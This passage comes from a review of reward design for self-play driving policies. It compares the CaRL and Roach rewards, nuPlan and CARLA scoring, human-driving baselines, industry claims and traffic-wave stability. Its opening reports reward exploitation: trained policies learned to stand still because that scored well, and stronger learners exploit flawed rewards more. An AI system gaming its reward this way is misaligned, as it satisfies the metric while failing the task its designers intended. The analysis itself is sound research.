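With large batches, training on the Roach reward got stuck producing cars that barely drove, because standing still scored well on position and direction. The simple reward did worse than the Roach reward at first but better at scale. Increasing training from 10 million to 300 million steps raised the driving score from 31 to 64. A rule-based planner reached 73, but it had advance information about each hazard that no real car would have. Pan and colleagues had found that stronger learners exploit a flawed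 reward more, but here more computing power made a simpler and better-aligned reward usable.

The simple reward still fails the check that Knox and colleagues applied to older ones. If we ignore discounting and minor infractions, a completed trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway earns $50 - 1 = 49$, and staying parked earns 0, so even a policy certain to crash halfway would score better than one that stays parked. Compared with a completed trip, a crash also loses 91 points if it happens after a tenth of the route, but only 2 if it happens just before the last hundredth.

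Jaeger and colleagues keep $T$ small for the same reason as Isele and colleagues, so that a policy early in training isn't penalised for starting to drive. The reward suits a benchmark in which every car has to set off, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a trip is worth the risk.

The benchmarks also disagree on what good driving is. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress. CaRL's reward, like CARLA's score, treats red lights and collisions similarly, since each ends the drive and loses one point. A system trained closely on either benchmark's score would learn that benchmark's priorities, even if drivers disagreed with them or they conflicted with the law.

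### How human driving scores

A low benchmark score for recorded human driving would suggest either that people drive badly or that the benchmark measures the wrong things. Jaeger and colleagues scored such driving on nuPlan. The nuPlan score, from 0 to 100, averages progress, time to collision, respect for the speed limit and comfort, and drops to zero after a collision or another serious fault. Depending on the version of the test, the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow the IDM and react to the car.

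| | Recorded traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| PDM-Closed, rules that extend the IDM | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner, imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |

The human ranks first in recorded traffic, so there is no sign of a large gap between this metric and how people drive. The human's low score in reacting traffic isn't a sign of one either, because the replayed human can't respond when IDM drivers move differently from the people in the recording. Between the two versions, the human's score for avoiding collisions fell 13.2 points, from 98.8 to 85.6, and the total score fell by the same amount.

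Even the 98.8 looks too low for real people, who don't crash in one 15-second scene out of 80. Some of the shortfall probably comes from errors in the recordings or in the controller that retraces the human path. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had a worse version of this problem when they replayed human actions reconstructed from recorded positions, and the car left the road more than 12 per cent of the time. A hand-written penalty for leaving the road would penalize those drives, though most of the drivers had presumably stayed on it.

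The top scores on nuPlan are therefore hard to interpret. In recorded traffic, the human driver and the best rule-based planner score within a point of each other, and faults in the reconstruction could explain the whole gap. Training a policy to gain that last point may teach it to deal with errors in the data. A high human score also can't confirm that the weights are right, because people could score equally well under a different weighting of comfort and progress, just as many rewards fit the same driver.

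### Claims about working vehicles

Companies reveal less about how they train the vehicles they operate. PlusAI (2026), which makes driving software for lorries, says that self-play lets its system rehearse difficult encounters millions of times, "anchored in real miles". It also says that its trained planner proposes several trajectories, which a separate safety layer checks for collisions and other basic constraints before the lorry follows one.

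This is a company's account of its own product, not a published test, and it doesn't establish how much each part contributes to safety. If the account is right, the system resembles that of Rosbach and colleagues, who also kept hard constraints outside the reward. Such a filter reduces the harm caused by setting the collision penalty too low. It can't correct a policy that stays within the constraints but follows too closely or brakes later than passengers like.

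We also can't infer from Waymo's published method how its deployed cars work. Lu and colleagues tested a research policy in simulation, and they mention a rule-based safety layer only as a possible later addition.

GIGAFLOW and CaRL also simplify driving by giving the policy the positions of other road users, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. End-to-end systems learn to drive directly from sensor data. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, want to bring self-play to these systems because recorded demonstrations cover a limited range of situations and often give the model no feedback on its own actions.

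### Traffic waves

Zhou and Laval's question about traffic waves remains open for these systems. The published tests of Waymo's method, GIGAFLOW, CaRL and the two self-play systems with a human penalty all took place in simulation, so they cannot show that a learned controller is string-stable in real traffic.

Most of the simulations were also too short to reveal the problem. The steady driver in the linear example amplifies only fluctuations that take longer than about 22 seconds, and the scenes from recorded traffic last between 8 and 15 seconds. In many of these scenes, the vehicles behind repeat recorded movements, so a car that brakes too hard can't slow them down. The scores also wouldn't include any delay to those vehicles, because they measure one car's progress and safety.

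GIGAFLOW could test whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes back along a line of cars, because it simulates long drives with many vehicles that react to each other. One GIGAFLOW experiment blocked all but one lane of a motorway, and after enough training every car merged and got through. That shows cooperation at a bottleneck, but not whether disturbances grow or shrink. Each car maximises its own reward, which doesn't include the time lost by drivers further back. A line of such cars might still damp disturbances, as Hart and colleagues' simulated cars did without any term for it.

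A policy tied to human driving may reproduce the delayed or excessive braking that makes human traffic unstable. A larger penalty for departing from human driving would then make the car easier for other drivers to predict but worse for the traffic behind it. Nobody has measured that trade-off for these systems. Measuring it would require a line of cars on a real road, like those Gunter and colleagues used to test commercial cruise control. The lead car would brake, and the learned policy would drive the cars behind it.
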